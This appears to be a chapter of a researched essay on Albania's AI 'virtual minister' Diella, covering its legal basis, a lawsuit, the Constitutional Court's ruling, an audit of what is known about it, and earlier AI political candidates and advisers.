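The legal change was much smaller than the announcement. President Bajram Begaj signed two decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". According to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*, the president's office said the first decree gave a function to the prime minister.

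On 18 September Rama used his own speaking time in parliament to play a video of Diella. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* quotes the avatar as saying it was hurt that people had called it unconstitutional, and promising to help people, not replace them. Opposition members protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes without the usual debate on the new government. Eighty-two Socialist members voted for the government, and the opposition did not vote. The protest was partly responsible for the lost debate, but the video also helped the government avoid questions, even though Diella was supposed to make government more transparent.

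A month later, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) found that Diella was still greeting e-Albania's users and giving them simple answers.

### The actress's lawsuit

Bisha had agreed to let the assistant on the e-Albania website use her face and voice. NOA's *Aktorja Anila Bisha padit Këshillin e Ministrave dhe AKSHI-n për ‘Diellën’* (2026) reports that her contract covered only that website and ended on 31 December 2025. In February 2026 she sued the government, the agency, a private company and Rama for €1 million, and asked for an order to stop them using her image while the case continued. She said people were harassing her online and that strangers in the street took her for a member of the government.

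The government denies misusing her image. Its spokeswoman called the lawsuit absurd but welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*.

On 23 February the Administrative Court of Tirana refused to suspend the avatar. NOA's *Kërkoi 1 milion USD nga 'Diella' për përdorim imazhi* (2026) reports that the judge also rejected the claim for damages. But Τα Νέα reported two weeks later that the main case was continuing, and Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha* describes the decision as applying only until a full judgment. So the claim for damages was probably still open in March.

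### The investigation into the agency

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that a year after Diella's appointment, the agency that built it was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. In a separate case, special prosecutors charged Belinda Balluku, then deputy prime minister, with interfering in tenders for infrastructure projects, which she denies.

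The journalist Katerina Sula goes further in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026), calling Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle money. No court ruling described here supports her accusation.

If investigators prove that people at the agency rigged tenders, that won't show that Diella did. But it would matter a great deal for Rama's argument, because the people who write Diella's instructions have relatives, even if software doesn't, and they could favour a company without anyone bribing Diella.

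### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike out the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. They argued that the president had no power to create this kind of ministry and that software couldn't meet the conditions for being a minister. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

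The court did so without deciding whether the appointment was constitutional, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* emphasises. It held that the decrees gave a task to one person, the prime minister, and set no general rule that it could review. It also held that these members couldn't bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they hadn't shown that anyone had interfered with their own powers. Tv Klan's *Gjykata Kushtetuese publikon vendimin e arsyetuar për ministren virtuale “Diella”* (2026) notes that the arrangement therefore stays in force.

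Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court found the decrees hadn't made Diella a member of the Council of Ministers. The court called it an AI platform that has no legal personality and can't act independently. Public bodies can use it to process data on tenders, but officials keep their legal powers and are responsible for whatever they do with its help. The court also said that humans must oversee such systems and be able to suspend them if somebody might have tampered with the data.

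This keeps a person answerable, but it also lets the government present Diella as a minister without meeting the legal requirements for one. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the rules on who may be a minister, and on what other posts a minister may hold, don't apply to Diella.

According to *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, disagreed with the majority and thought the court should have decided the constitutional question. In their view, a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and presenting software as one is more than a matter of image because it conflicts with the laws on how the government is organised. This seems the better account of the title's effect, since the public may well believe that a minister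 called Diella makes decisions. The majority's answer is still useful to anyone harmed by a tender, because under it an official can't blame the software.

### What Diella does now

The newest version of the assistant, 4.0, lets people ask for a service in ordinary language, then opens it and helps them complete the procedure. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports a video message in which the avatar gave totals of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents since January 2025. By September 2025 the government had counted 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents, according to Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. If these figures are right, many Albanians use the assistant, and it may well save them a trip to an office where somebody could ask for a bribe.

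Progress on tenders is much harder to find. The same video presented a reform that centralises government purchasing and described Diella's task as contributing to it. Java News' *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reports that Rama told a peace forum in Paris his government was working on a procurement process run entirely by AI and hoped it would succeed. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he presented Diella to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

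Even a system that judged every bid fairly couldn't guarantee clean tenders, because much of the cheating can happen before bids arrive. Suppose a health ministry wants 100 ambulances, and an official adds a requirement for a type of engine that only his cousin's company sells. The system receives one valid bid and correctly picks it. The official can also cheat after the award, by approving expensive extras for a company that won with a low price.

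AI could help with both problems. It could compare the ministry's requirements with those for thousands of earlier purchases, warn when only one company can meet them, and flag contracts whose price rises after the award. But it would need access to every stage from the first draft to the last payment, and somebody independent of the ministry would have to act on its warnings.

### An audit of Diella

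The table below shows what is known about Diella. "Documented" means that a decree, a court or independent reporting supports the answer. "Claimed" means that only the government's statements support it. "Unknown" means that the decrees, the reported court rulings and the government's statements don't answer the question.

| Question | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| What did the decrees delegate to Diella? | Nothing. They made the prime minister responsible for setting it up and running it. | Documented |
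| What does it do for citizens? | It guides them through e-Albania and helps them get documents. | Documented, but the usage figures are claimed |
| What does it do in tenders? | The court describes a tool for processing data. Whether it has ranked bids or chosen a winner is unclear. | Unknown |
| Whose interest is it set to serve? | The public's, through easier services and honest tenders. | Claimed |
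| What data does it use for tenders? | Data from procurement procedures, but which data, and who checks them, is unclear. | Unknown |
| What rule would it use to choose a winner? | The government's descriptions don't include one. | Unknown |
| Has anyone measured its performance? | The government counts interactions and documents. | Claimed |
| Has it reduced corruption? | Counts of interactions can't show this. | Unknown |
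| Who has to explain a decision? | The public body or official with the legal power to make it. | Documented |
| Who hears appeals? | Albania has a commission for complaints about tenders. Whether a losing bidder could see what Diella contributed is unclear. | Documented for ordinary tenders, unknown for Diella's part |
| Who can remove it? | The prime minister, who is responsible for running it. | Documented |

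The documented answers are mostly about people's powers, and how the software would decide is unknown. No published rule connects citizens' wishes with a decision, so nobody can use the three tests to show that Diella is a collective procedure. Diella is a government tool that Rama can change or switch off. It has no power of its own, so it isn't a benevolent dictator either.

The Albanian government could provide much of the missing information cheaply. It could publish a list of the tenders in which officials used Diella, showing the system's recommendation beside the official's decision. To measure the effect on corruption, which a count of three million website interactions can't do, it could use Diella for a randomly chosen half of a few hundred similar purchases. An independent audit office would then compare the two halves on prices, the number of companies that bid and how often the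 cost rose later.

### AI candidates

Albania's government appointed Diella, but most earlier attempts to put AI into office were election campaigns. In most of these, a human representing the software would have held the seat.

| AI system | Election | Votes | Who would have held the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | New Zealand's 2020 general election (planned) | None, because it never stood | Unclear |
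| Alisa | Russia's 2018 presidential election | None, because it wasn't on the ballot | Unclear |
| Leader Lars, of the Synthetic Party | Denmark's 2022 general election | None, because the party didn't qualify | A human party member |
| AI Steve | Brighton Pavilion, Britain's 2024 general election | 179 (0.3%) | Steve Endacott, a businessman |
| VIC | Mayoral primary in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 | 327 (about 3%) | Victor Miller, who worked at a library |

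SAM was a chatbot that discussed politics with New Zealanders on Facebook Messenger. Alisa was a voice assistant from the Russian technology company Yandex, and tens of thousands of people endorsed it on a campaign website. Neither could legally take office.

The Synthetic Party, which a Danish artists' collective helped to found, wanted to represent people who don't vote. Its chatbot drew on the programmes of small fringe parties, and one resulting policy was a basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, more than twice the average Danish wage. But the party had no good reason to think non-voters agreed with fringe parties. Some non-voters may be content with the government or too busy to vote. The party also fell far short of the roughly 20,000 signatures it needed to stand for election.

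Miller built VIC on OpenAI's ChatGPT, gave it documents from city council meetings, and promised to follow its decisions if he became mayor. That would have made VIC more like a ruler than a collective procedure, because it would have relied on its own judgement of the documents. During the campaign, OpenAI cut off his access because he had broken its rules on political campaigning, and he had to set VIC up again. If a mayor had depended on VIC, a company in another state could have halted much of the city's decision-making.

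AI Steve came closest to a collective procedure. Residents could tell the chatbot what they wanted at any hour, and it would help turn their suggestions into policies. A panel of local people would then score the policies, and Endacott promised to vote in parliament for those with majority support. However, the panel would have consisted of volunteers, who might have wanted different things from other residents. The chatbot came from a company that Endacott chaired, and British law would not have forced him to keep his promise. He lost the election, so nobody found out whether he would have voted against his own opinion.

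The few votes these candidates won are weak evidence of how much support AI government has, because little-known independents usually do badly in British elections whatever they propose. Michihito Matsuda, a human candidate for mayor of the Japanese city of Tama, did better in 2018. He promised to let AI shape the city's policies and won about 4,000 votes, or 9%, though only three candidates ran. Still, AI Steve's 0.3% shows that the support for AI members of parliament in IE University's survey doesn't predict how people will vote.

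### Party leaders and cabinet advisers

Since 2025 more organisations have given AI a political title. In September of that year a small Japanese party, the Path to Rebirth, announced that an AI system would become its leader after its founder resigned. The party had won no seats in that summer's elections. A doctoral student, Koki Okumura, would assist the AI. The party said the AI would help decide how to distribute its resources but wouldn't control its members' political activities, so the AI would have much less power than its title suggested.

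The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Ministers keep the power to decide. The government is also unelected, so this arrangement provides little evidence about how AI might replace leaders whom voters can remove.

AI can influence a government without an official title. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. Critics pointed out that nobody had elected ChatGPT. A prime minister who regularly follows a chatbot's advice might give it more real power than Diella has, with no decree for anyone to challenge in court.

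### Why these cases don't test the proposal

None of these systems decided policy from a whole society's preferences, as Berdoz and Wattenhofer's proposed system would. Diella has a ministerial title and a popular help service. VIC had documents but no survey of residents, and AI Steve had a method for collecting views but never won a seat. Supporters of government by AI can therefore fairly say that Diella's troubles don't refute the idea, but they also couldn't have used Diella as evidence if it had gone well.

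These cases provide evidence about how people use and respond to the label "AI politician". The word "minister" brought Diella worldwide attention before anyone had shown that it could handle a tender. The title also made responsibility less clear, and a court took more than a year to explain that Diella wasn't legally a minister. Opponents had to argue about whether software can hold office, when they might have learned more by asking which officials would write its rules and who would audit them.

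A town could test the actual idea without giving an AI system any title. Suppose it has €1 million a year for its parks. The council would publish a formula for combining residents' wishes, and an independent office would ask a random sample of residents to rate several possible budgets. The AI system would predict the effects of each budget and choose one, which would take effect after a month unless the council overruled it. The council would keep making the decisions itself for a randomly chosen half of the parks. After three years, the office would ask people living near each group of parks how satisfied they were with them, without mentioning AI, and publish the results along with every decision the council had overruled.
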